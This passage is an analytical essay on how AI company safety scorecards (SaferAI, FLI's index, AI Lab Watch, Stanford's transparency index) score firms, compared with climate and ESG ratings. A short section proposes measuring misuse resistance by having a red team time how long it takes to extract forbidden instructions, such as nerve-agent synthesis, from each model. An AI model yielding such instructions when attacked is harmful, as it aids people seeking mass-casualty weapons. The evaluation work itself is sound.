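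SaferAI gives a framework one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if SaferAI considers it exemplary. The marks are closer together at both ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than separating two middling answers.

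Each criterion has its own checklist. One criterion requires the framework to state clearly the most risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A description of an unacceptable scenario can also count. "We take catastrophic risk seriously" would earn little or nothing because it sets no limit. Firm wording earns more than hedged wording such as "we may consider".

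SaferAI then takes weighted averages, first within groups of criteria and then across them. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces the weights and marks from SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which show how this worked for Anthropic:

1. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks described in published research, and 10% for explaining why it had left some out. The two criteria count equally, so its mark for known risks was (50% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 30%.
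2. Known risks make up 40% of the risk identification score, so this contributed 0.40 × 30% = 12 percentage points.
3. Looking for unknown risks makes up another 20%. Anthropic got 0% for this, so it added nothing.
4. Anthropic's score for the whole dimension was 28%. The other 16 points therefore came from risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could turn into actual harm.

Because of the weights, a single improvement can have little effect on a company's total. Coverage of published risks counts for half of 40% of a quarter of the total, or 5%. If Anthropic had raised its mark on that criterion from 50% to 75%, its total would have risen by only 1.25 points.

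For some criteria, SaferAI counts only the better of two approaches. For example, a company that does not plan thorough tests of its own can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do them.

In the December study, one researcher first marked three dimensions and another marked governance. Two more then checked that the team had treated all the companies consistently. SaferAI published over 100,000 words of explanation, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement. A company that objects to a mark can look up the sentence SaferAI relied on, whereas a company unhappy with its FLI grade has only a summary of the reviewers' comments and the evidence they read.

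### SaferAI's results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic had the highest total in December 2025:

(26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) ÷ 4 = 34%

The full results were:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
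| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
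| **Peer ceiling** | **47%** | **28%** | **54%** | **75%** | **51%** |

G42's third place needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped to write its framework.

The scores range from 8% to 34%. SaferAI set a high standard to show how far AI companies are behind industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

A company could reasonably object that nobody meets a standard like that. SaferAI's peer ceiling answers this objection. It is the score a company would get if, for every criterion, it adopted the best provision found at any of the twelve. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted. If one company scored 75% and 10%, and another scored 25% and 50%, their averages would be 42.5% and 37.5%. The peer ceiling would be the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%.

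Across all 65 criteria the peer ceiling is 51%, nearly three times the median, so a typical company could greatly improve its framework by copying commitments its competitors have already made. (The study's abstract gives the ceiling as 54%, but the ceilings for the four dimensions average 51%.)

How much companies could gain by copying each other varies by dimension. In risk governance the peer ceiling is 75% and the median only 20%, so good provisions exist but few companies have adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is 28%, which OpenAI already scores, so it would gain almost nothing by copying others. A higher score would require better provisions than any company has written so far. The same is true of looking for unknown risks, where no company scored more than 10%.

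The peer ceiling still measures documents. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process but cannot tell whether the process is well designed. For example, a company can get a good mark for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful.

### Why SaferAI stopped scoring other documents

For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read everything relevant that companies had published, including research papers and the technical documents released with new models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI based its July 2025 ratings on the companies' safety frameworks instead.

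SaferAI gives three reasons for the change. First, a framework formally commits a company to continuing work, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. Anthropic, for instance, published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, so they could earn extra credit through volume alone. Third, even one company's technical documents vary so much in detail between models that they are hard to mark consistently.

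The narrower scope makes the grading fairer and easier to check, but it leaves out real safety work. When Google scored 20% in July 2025, SaferAI's founder said the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both scored lower that month than in October 2024, but SaferAI had stopped counting some of their published work between the two ratings, so the lower scores don't show that either company had become less careful.

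The December 2025 scores are also no longer the latest, because SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to FLI. Several of the frameworks have changed since the study as well. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. The table above is best read as a record of what companies had committed to in 2025.

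### AI Lab Watch and Stanford's transparency index

AI Lab Watch covered more than SaferAI does now, including work that companies had done outside their frameworks. Stein-Perlman grouped the actions that companies ought to take into weighted categories and judged how far each company had gone. As with SaferAI, the result was an overall percentage.

This made a large difference for some companies. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI's December study gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. SaferAI gave Meta credit for explicitly committing in its framework to risk modeling and to monitoring systems after release. AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research, where Google DeepMind had done much more. Stein-Perlman has stopped updating the site, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

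Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only disclosure. The university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) goes through a list of indicators and decides whether a company has disclosed enough to earn each point. For example, one indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, concerns crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training AI. To earn the point, a company has to name its crawler and explain how website owners can opt out. Anthropic had named ClaudeBot and explained how it treats opt-out instructions. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic a zero on the next indicator, which concerns the use of customers' data in training.

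A company can earn these points by describing a practice that many people would dislike. CDP scores companies similarly at its Disclosure level, before it assesses whether they are acting on what they reported. A high transparency score means a company is easier to assess, but it doesn't measure how safe the company's practices are.

The four scorecards compare as follows:

| | FLI AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
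|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public information, outside test results and a company survey | Safety frameworks only, since 2025 | Companies' policies, research and other safety work | What companies disclose about their models and how they build them |
| Scoring rule | Average of experts' letter grades in each domain, then of the six domains | Weighted average of marks on 65 criteria | Credit for desirable actions in weighted categories | A point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough |
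| Verification | FLI cannot check companies' claims independently | SaferAI takes frameworks at face value | Stein-Perlman worked as an outsider, without auditing companies | Points are for disclosure, whether or not the practice is a good one |
| Company review | Companies can answer the survey before grading, but the published method has no stage for comments on draft grades | SaferAI publishes its reasons for each mark, which companies can dispute | Stein-Perlman ran the site and decided the scores alone | Stanford CRFM gives its reasons for individual points |

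## Choosing what to score: commitments, practices or results

A rater can score what a company promises, what it does, or what happens as a result. The AI scorecards don't all score the same thing, which explains much of why their ratings of companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind differ.

Suppose a developer worries that its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its written promise to test every new model for this risk is a commitment, and the testing its staff then carry out is a practice. The result is how much help an attacker can get from the model after release. For a steelmaker, the commitment is an emissions target, the practice is replacing coal-fired furnaces, and the result is the carbon dioxide the plant emits.

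Commitments are the easiest to score because they are in writing, and they are often the only evidence about models that do not exist yet. But a company may not keep them, and one that does more than it promises will score too low. Practices are better evidence of effort, but a company can follow them badly, and outsiders see only some of them. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, cannot score how much companies spend protecting their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Results matter most to the public, but they arrive late, and for the worst AI risks they may arrive only after a catastrophe. They also depend partly on luck.

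### Where the AI scorecards sit

SaferAI scores only commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that this can underrate companies that have good internal practices but document them sparsely, and overrate companies that write detailed promises and then ignore them. They say they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

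SaferAI scores whether a company has a process, not how good it is, so a company could promise an outside audit, choose auditors with too little expertise or independence, and still score well. To judge quality, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

The Future of Life Institute scores commitments, practices and results. Its Safety Frameworks domain covers commitments. Its Risk Assessment domain covers practices, and the institute specifies "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Current Harms is meant to cover results, but it also includes practices such as watermarking. The other three domains mix these categories. Governance & Accountability, for example, covers both a company's whistleblowing policy and its treatment of whistleblowers.

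Averaging the six domains can hide large differences. Alibaba Cloud got a C- for Current Harms, where reviewers found its benchmark results better than expected, and a D- for Safety Frameworks. Meta got a D- for Current Harms and a C- for Safety Frameworks. The two companies would have the same average across these domains, even though Alibaba Cloud did better on results than on commitments and Meta did the reverse. TPI avoids this problem by publishing Management Quality and Carbon Performance separately.

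### Whether companies with better climate plans emit less

Scoring commitments makes most sense if companies with better commitments go on to do less harm. Stelling and colleagues say that if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, raising the typical framework to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer. Nobody can yet test that assumption for AI, but climate researchers have tested the equivalent for emissions.

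TPI compared companies' Management Quality levels with the later change in their emissions intensity. Dietz, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *TPI State of Transition Report 2024*, give results for two groups:

| Year of the Management Quality score | Companies | Period | Average cut, Level 4 | Average cut, Levels 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 72 | 2017–2021 | 9.6% | About 3.6% |
| 2018 | 151 | 2018–2021 | 3.8% | 4.7% |

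In the 2017 group, the better-managed companies cut their emissions intensity 2.7 times as much as the worse-managed ones, a statistically significant difference, though only at the 90% level for the averages. In the larger 2018 group they did slightly worse, but not significantly so. Because the pandemic distorted emissions in 2020 and 2021, the TPI team tried leaving out airlines and, separately, stopping the comparison in 2020. Neither change produced a significant link. Electricity was the exception, where Level 4 companies made larger cuts. The team also cites a FTSE Russell study of more than 2,000 companies that found a positive link from 2019 to 2022 but included no statistical tests.

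The link looks much stronger for 2050. Dietz and colleagues found that 74% of companies at Level 5 were in line with the Below 2°C or 1.5°C path for that year, compared with 53% at Level 4 and smaller shares at lower levels. They point out that most Management Quality questions do not concern targets, so overlap between the two measures does not fully explain the link. But a company's 2050 position depends on its own targets, so the finding shows that companies with good management set more ambitious targets, not that they will have lower emissions.

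TPI's next report, Amin, Ashraf and colleagues' *State of the corporate transition 2025*, covered 2,000 companies and examined more closely whether their plans were credible. The share of companies in line with 1.5°C in the long term rose from 9% in the 2020 assessment to 30% in 2024, according to the Transition Pathway Initiative's *TPI Strategic Advisory Committee Reflection* (2025). But the TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025) reported that 98% of companies had not disclosed plans to move capital out of carbon-intensive assets or to align their spending with their long-term goals.

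TPI's chair, David Russell (2025), in *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, described a "disconnect" between companies' targets and the emissions cuts they report. Carmakers and electricity utilities reduced their emissions most between 2020 and 2023, while oil and gas companies made the slowest progress. Russell thinks this is probably because cars and electricity have more proven low-carbon technology. If so, even measured results depend partly on a company's industry, not only on how well it is managed.

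### What the peer-reviewed studies found

In *Assessing corporate climate action*, Klaaßen, Lohmüller and Steffen (2024) used CDP data to study a larger group of 1,749 companies in OECD countries from 2010 to 2022. They compared the companies' reported use of 13 policies, such as board oversight, an internal carbon price and bonuses tied to climate goals, with their Scope 1 and 2 emissions the following year.

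Individual policies were only weakly linked to later emissions. There was some evidence that companies with a comprehensive mix of policies had lower total emissions. Under the looser of the study's two definitions, a comprehensive mix had at least one policy from each of four areas: targets, governance, implementation, and monitoring and verification of emissions.

An earlier version of the work shows that these links depend on how companies are compared. In *Effectiveness of Non-state Climate Action*, Klaassen and Steffen (2023) first compared companies with others in the same industry and region, and some individual policies seemed to help. When they used company fixed effects, which in effect compare each company with itself in other years, no individual policy had a statistically significant effect. The policy mix was still associated with lower total emissions, but no longer with lower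 emissions per dollar of revenue.

*Whether Voluntary GHG Disclosure Could Help Improve Subsequent GHG Performance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) even found that when a company's disclosure score rose, its emissions intensity tended to get worse the following year. The study examined 1,646 companies in 44 countries between 2009 and 2014. It used CDP's old disclosure score, which ran from 0 to 100 and measured how completely a company had answered CDP's questionnaire.

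The effect was small. A ten-point rise in the score went with about 0.005 extra tonnes of direct emissions per thousand dollars of revenue (the study's coefficient is 0.053 per 100 points), or roughly 3% of the sample average of 0.19 tonnes. The link appeared in developed economies but not in developing ones. It also disappeared when the researchers took emissions figures from company reports and other public sources instead of CDP. They suspect companies had made those figures look better than they were.

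By contrast, an earlier study of the world's 500 largest companies, by Wei Qian and Stefan Schaltegger, found that companies that disclosed more went on to improve. Li and colleagues suggest that very large companies face too much scrutiny to keep talking without acting. Their own sample included many companies under less pressure.

None of these studies tests whether a company with an A from CDP today will emit less than one with a C. Klaaßen and colleagues studied policies rather than grades, and CDP replaced the old disclosure score with its four levels in 2016. The companies also chose to report, so the results may not apply to companies that refused.

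Targets that outsiders have checked may be a better sign. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) found that a company's past emissions best predicted its future ones, but that adopting a science-based target, which an outside body validates, led to further cuts. Averages for such groups need care, however. *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* (Ruiz Manuel and Blok, 2023) covered 102 large members of voluntary schemes, including the one that validates these targets. The companies' combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 35.6% between 2015 and 2019, but a few heavy emitters made most of the cuts.

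### What a correlation cannot show

Even a strong link would not prove that good plans cause lower emissions. A utility might have an excellent plan but close a coal plant because of a carbon tax. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* how hard it is to separate voluntary cuts from those caused by public policy. Competent managers may also write better plans and run cleaner factories without either causing the other.

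Klaaßen and colleagues say they are testing prediction, which is enough for an investor choosing between two companies. A rater who wants to change what companies do also needs to know whether the practices it scores cause better results. FLI, for example, hopes its grades will push developers to adopt better practices, which helps only if the practices themselves reduce risk.

The climate evidence gives AI raters some reason to look for outside checks and a full set of connected measures, and to be wary of giving much credit for any one policy. There is little reason to treat a framework score as a forecast of harm, since the climate studies found mostly weak links even with thousands of yearly emissions figures. An AI researcher who wanted to repeat those studies would first need an outcome to measure in place of emissions.

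### Possible AI counterparts to emissions

Four candidates could stand in for emissions, but each falls short on at least one of three tests:

| Candidate | Can outsiders measure it? | Can they compare companies? | Does it bear on severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | Yes, if they can use the model | Yes, every model gets the same questions | Only loosely |
| Incident records | Only for incidents that become public | Poorly, because usage and press attention differ | Mostly for harms that have already happened |
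| Resistance to misuse | Yes, by attacking the safeguards | Yes, if testers have the same skill, time and access | Closely for misuse, less so for loss of control |
| Quality of dangerous-capability testing | Only if companies publish their methods | Partly, since companies test different things | Closely, but it is a practice and not a result |

**Safety benchmarks** are standard sets of test questions. Those used by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) check, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and stays honest under pressure. FLI's reviewers thought that passing them showed little more than "basic functionality", and FLI advises readers to treat the scores as a minimum standard. OpenAI's scores were among the best, but the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing the company and alleges that it removed safeguards over time. Ren, Basart and colleagues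 found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer can therefore improve its score just by building a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous.

**Incident records** deal with real harm, but a company with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a million, even if its product is safer. A fair comparison would divide incidents by use, much as TPI divides emissions by output, and would need comparable usage figures from every company. Blame is also hard to assign. FLI's reviewers marked Google DeepMind down partly because of lawsuits involving Character.ai, a separate chatbot company. The Index also describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had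 used the system, and a rater would have little chance of finding out.

**Resistance to misuse** comes closer to a physical measurement. A rater could have one team attack every company's safeguards and record how long it takes to get forbidden instructions, such as how to make a nerve agent. This would resemble a crash test, in which every car hits the same wall at the same speed. The results would go out of date as attackers found new methods, so the rater would have to repeat the tests. The tests would also provide little evidence of whether a model might act against its developer's wishes when nobody is attacking it.

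**Dangerous-capability testing** deals most directly with severe harm, but its results are easy to misread. A careful company may find an alarming ability that a careless one would miss, so marking companies down for alarming findings would reward the careless one. FLI avoids this by scoring the quality of the tests, such as how hard testers tried to draw out a model's full abilities. It gives credit for using versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Its reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

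A good score for testing makes the test results more believable, just as a good score for a factory's emissions meter makes its readings more believable, but someone still has to look at the results. Resistance to misuse is probably the best measure of results among the four, provided raters do not present it as a measure of all severe risk.

### Disagreements about values

Some disputes about indicators would remain even with perfect data, because they concern what a responsible company ought to do.

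Mistral has complained that the Index penalises open-weight models despite the independent scrutiny they allow, and this is partly right. One indicator in the Current Harms domain scores companies on whether they stop people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company that lets anyone download and modify its models can hardly score well on this.

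The counterargument is that the danger is real whatever the benefits, and a safety rating has to count it. In any case, the indicator does not explain Mistral's F. Mistral has no published safety framework, did badly on the benchmarks and did not answer FLI's survey. If reviewers had added a full grade point to its Current Harms score, its overall score would have risen by 0.17, from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still an F. A fairer indicator for open models might score companies on whether they tested, before release, what the model could do with its safeguards removed, because a cautious open developer could do well on that.

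Chinese companies could object that the scorecards favour places where companies publish voluntary promises. A developer that has to follow binding national rules may see less need to write its own framework. The Future of Life Institute tries to allow for this by explaining Chinese regulation in its grading sheets. Its reviewers still criticised companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, calling this "complete passivity". TPI has a similar difficulty. Dietz and colleagues found that 70% of the Chinese companies they assessed were below Level 3, compared with fewer than 5% in Europe and Japan. They warn that investors who ignore regional circumstances could withdraw money from the countries that most need it for the transition.

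FLI also asks how far a company supplies armed forces and what safeguards it applies. Some readers will think any such work should lower a safety grade, while others will think democracies need capable AI for their defence. FLI's reviewers also applied the indicator unevenly, explicitly counting defence work against only Anthropic although most companies in the Index seek or accept it.

FLI's largest choice is to give existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its future, its own domain. FLI acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. A sceptic can argue that a sixth of the grade should not depend on a danger nobody has observed. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere's safety framework similarly leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, because the company considers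 the research immature. One of FLI's own reviewers complained that companies' testing concentrates on too narrow a set of dangers and is "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

FLI answers that leading researchers regard planning for existential risk as urgent. A simpler argument is that several of these companies say they intend to build AI that exceeds human abilities, so it is reasonable to ask how they would control it. Waiting for evidence of harm would make little sense if the harm could not be undone.

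Readers can use FLI's overall scores and grade boundaries to estimate how much including the Existential Safety domain matters. Without it, Anthropic would have scored between about 2.85 and 2.94, which is a B- instead of a C+. OpenAI would have moved from a C to a C+, and Google DeepMind would have kept its C. The top four companies would have stayed in the same order, so a reader who rejects the domain can still use most of the ranking, but should think somewhat better of Anthropic and OpenAI. FLI could publish these alternative grades itself, as TPI does when it compares a utility with both a global and a regional benchmark.

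## Setting weights and grades that others could reproduce

Two raters can agree on what to score and still give the same company different grades. Investors have long had this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as pollution, working conditions and executive pay. Researchers have measured how much ESG agencies disagree and why, and AI raters can learn from the results.

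### Why ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if their ratings were unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in the top tenth of one agency's list could be below average on another's. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, while each ESG agency has its own idea of good conduct.

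To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** two agencies judge the same subject by different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
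- **Scope (38%):** one agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Weight (6%):** two agencies consider the same subject but count it differently.

In a second breakdown of the disagreement, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. If the six agencies had agreed only on weights, they would still have disagreed nearly as much.

The agencies even differed on facts that should be easy to look up. The correlation was only 0.59 for the category covering whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people.

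Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", often called a halo effect. A company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest that analysts may specialise in companies rather than subjects, so a good general impression of a company affects every score. A rater can reduce this effect by having one analyst score the same indicator for every company before moving on to the next indicator.

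### How far the AI scorecards agree

Five companies appear in both the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) Index and SaferAI's December 2025 study. The table ranks them against each other and adds FLI's next edition:

| Company | FLI, Winter 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 3 |
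| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The usual formula for a rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For the first two columns, the squared differences add up to 6 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders of five companies match SaferAI's order at least as well.

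The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in score. In Winter 2025, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta scored 1.10. If Meta had ranked above xAI, as it did in Summer 2026, the correlation would have been 0.90.

Five companies are too few to repeat the ESG calculation, but differences in scope clearly explain some of the disagreement, since FLI considers much more than safety frameworks.

Differences in scope cannot fully explain why FLI's and SaferAI's ratings disagree, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses the same four headings as SaferAI's study. In Winter 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+ in that domain and gave Meta a D+. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, and both far below Anthropic and OpenAI.

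The two groups' published explanations suggest that they measured differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest mark of any company for risk modelling, 41%, and marked Google DeepMind down for loose wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". FLI's reviewers also liked parts of Meta's framework but thought it set the trigger for safeguards too high. This objection could not lower Meta's mark from SaferAI, which does not judge how well a threshold is chosen.

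AI Lab Watch agrees with FLI on these two companies, but its scores for particular subjects can differ considerably from FLI's. For planning, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. FLI's reviewers gave all three a D for Existential Safety that winter. That domain includes safety research as well as strategy, so OpenAI could make up for a poor plan with good research.

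### Why two scorecards may count as less than two

FLI and AI Lab Watch both score Google DeepMind above Meta, while the third scorecard ranks them the other way. The two that agree shouldn't count as separate votes, because FLI relies partly on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. If AI Lab Watch had overcounted Google DeepMind's research, both of the company's scores could be too high.

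FLI's borrowing from SaferAI could have a similar effect. In 2025 FLI reproduced SaferAI's marks for risk identification, and reviewers who have seen another rater's marks may move their own closer to them.

Similarly, two of the six ratings in the ESG study, KLD and MSCI, came from the same provider and probably relied on much the same data. Differences in measurement caused only 17% of the disagreement between them, compared with 56% on average. Their closer agreement on measurement does not independently confirm that either rating's measurements were correct.

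Disagreement between raters can be more informative when they share evidence. FLI and SaferAI used much of the same material on Google DeepMind's framework but reached different conclusions, so missing information probably doesn't explain the difference. Readers can therefore focus on whether loose wording or a badly chosen threshold is the worse fault.

### When the weights decide who is ahead

The next table shows how four companies' scores would change if one of SaferAI's four equally weighted dimensions counted double:

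| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as SaferAI has them | **34.3** | 33.3 | **21.3** | 20.3 |
| Risk identification doubled | 32.6 | **33.0** | **21.6** | 20.6 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation doubled | 31.6 | **32.2** | **22.4** | 20.4 |
| Risk treatment doubled | **35.6** | 34.2 | 21.0 | **21.6** |
| Risk governance doubled | **37.2** | 33.6 | **20.0** | 18.4 |

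For example, Google DeepMind's score with risk treatment doubled is (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) ÷ 5 = 21.6. Google DeepMind overtakes Meta once risk treatment makes up more than about 34% of the total, instead of 25%. Someone who thinks actual safeguards matter more than the other three dimensions could easily choose a weight like that.

First place is just as sensitive. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if either risk identification or risk analysis and evaluation counts double.

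The calculation starts from whole percentages, so rounding could explain some of these small gaps. The safest reading is that Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, with Meta and Google DeepMind tied some way behind. The gap between the two pairs is real, since OpenAI scored higher than both Meta and Google DeepMind on all four dimensions and no choice of weights could put either ahead of it.

This is consistent with the finding by Berg and colleagues that weights explain only 6% of disagreement in ESG ratings, because they measured disagreement across 924 companies. An AI scorecard covers about ten, and many readers look first at the ranking, so a one-point lead can get more attention than it deserves. A rater can prevent this by publishing a table like the one above and saying which rankings hold under any reasonable weights.

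### When a grade boundary does the work

OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C between FLI's last two editions, because its score slipped from just above the 2.30 boundary to just below it. Other companies' scores fell further without any change of grade:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
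| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |

The Future of Life Institute's summary table puts a downward arrow beside OpenAI's grade and none beside Google DeepMind's. The gap between their scores had grown from 0.23 to 0.27, but a reader who looked only at the letter grades would think that Google DeepMind had caught up with OpenAI.

OpenAI's decline of 0.03 may not reflect anything the company did. Two of the eight Winter reviewers left the panel and one new reviewer joined. Suppose all seven Summer reviewers graded every domain, and the new reviewer graded each company one step lower than the person they replaced would have. A step is usually worth 0.3, so every company's score would fall by about 0.3 ÷ 7 = 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's decline. With fewer reviewers per domain, the effect would be larger.

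FLI could avoid such false alarms by changing a grade only when the score crosses a boundary by some margin, such as 0.1. OpenAI would then have kept its C+. But two companies with the same score could receive different grades because their previous grades differed. A simpler option would be to display the score as prominently as the letter grade.

### Expert discretion, fixed rubrics and minimum requirements

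Experts who set their own weights, as FLI's reviewers do, can respond to things that nobody thought to put on a checklist. They can also judge quality, as FLI's reviewers did with Meta's threshold. But another panel might give different grades.

In 2026, FLI's reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that had published almost nothing on whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. A fixed rule on missing evidence, like CDP's zero for a blank answer, would have settled this in advance. FLI acknowledges the tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

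SaferAI's fixed rubric makes the marks much easier to check, but someone still has to judge whether a passage "partially" addresses a criterion, for 25%, or "moderately" addresses it, for 50%. Stelling and colleagues say that reasonable evaluators might disagree about such cases. They revised their marks until they had few disagreements left. This probably improved the marks, but readers cannot tell how often the researchers differed at first. SaferAI could have two people mark a sample of criteria separately and publish how often they agreed.

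A percentage without a rubric is even harder to interpret. When Stein-Perlman relaunched AI Lab Watch, one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose something between a free panel and a detailed checklist. Graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each of seven criteria:

- **Credibility:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
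- **Robustness:** does it allow for uncertainty, for example with safety margins and backup measures?
- **Feasibility:** how hard would the commitments be to meet?
- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to keep them?
- **Empowerment:** do the staff responsible have enough resources and independence?
- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do independent experts review the framework, and do outsiders audit how the company carries it out?

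Each criterion has two to four more specific questions, 21 in all. The rubric also defines the grades in words. A framework with a C meets the core of a criterion but has "notable areas for improvement", while one with a D meets it only partly and has "major" ones. The researchers admit that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, especially in the middle of the scale, and may score inconsistently.

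The rubric covers more than SaferAI's checklist, since graders judge whether a framework would work and whether the company is likely to follow it. It is also harder to apply, because graders need expertise in AI safety, which is scarce, and for some criteria they would need information from inside the company.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because the criteria are not equally important. They imagine a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. On FLI's scale, those grades would average (5 × 4.0) ÷ 7 = 2.86, a B-. That is higher than any company's overall score in the 2026 Index, yet the framework would not keep risks acceptable even if the company followed it perfectly.

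For raters who do want one number, they suggest multiplying instead of averaging:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Effectiveness covers the first two criteria, adherence the next three and assurance the last two. Multiplying the category scores penalises a very low score much more than averaging them does. A framework that scores 90%, 90% and 10% has a higher average than one that scores 60% in each category (63% against 60%), but a far lower product (0.08 against 0.22).

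However, the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking. They multiply every company's result by the same amount, so doubling the weight for effectiveness doubles everyone's score. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to use the weights as exponents, for example by squaring the effectiveness score.

Minimum requirements, like CDP's essential criteria, deal with serious weaknesses more bluntly. A rater could fail any framework that got an F for credibility, whatever its other marks. Companies would know what they had to fix, and nobody would have to argue about weights.

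Such a rule also discards information. If FLI had required at least a C- in every domain for an overall C, none of the nine companies would have received a C in 2026, because the best grade for Existential Safety was a D+. The letter grades would then have shown less of the difference between Anthropic's 2.66 and Google DeepMind's 2.01, though readers might have found them a fair description of the industry.

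Minimum requirements are reproducible only if they concern facts. Two raters will usually agree on whether a company has published a safety framework, but may disagree on whether the framework is adequate. Even factual requirements need precise definitions and a cut-off date, as the ESG agencies' disagreement about chairs and chief executives suggests.

### What a rater should publish

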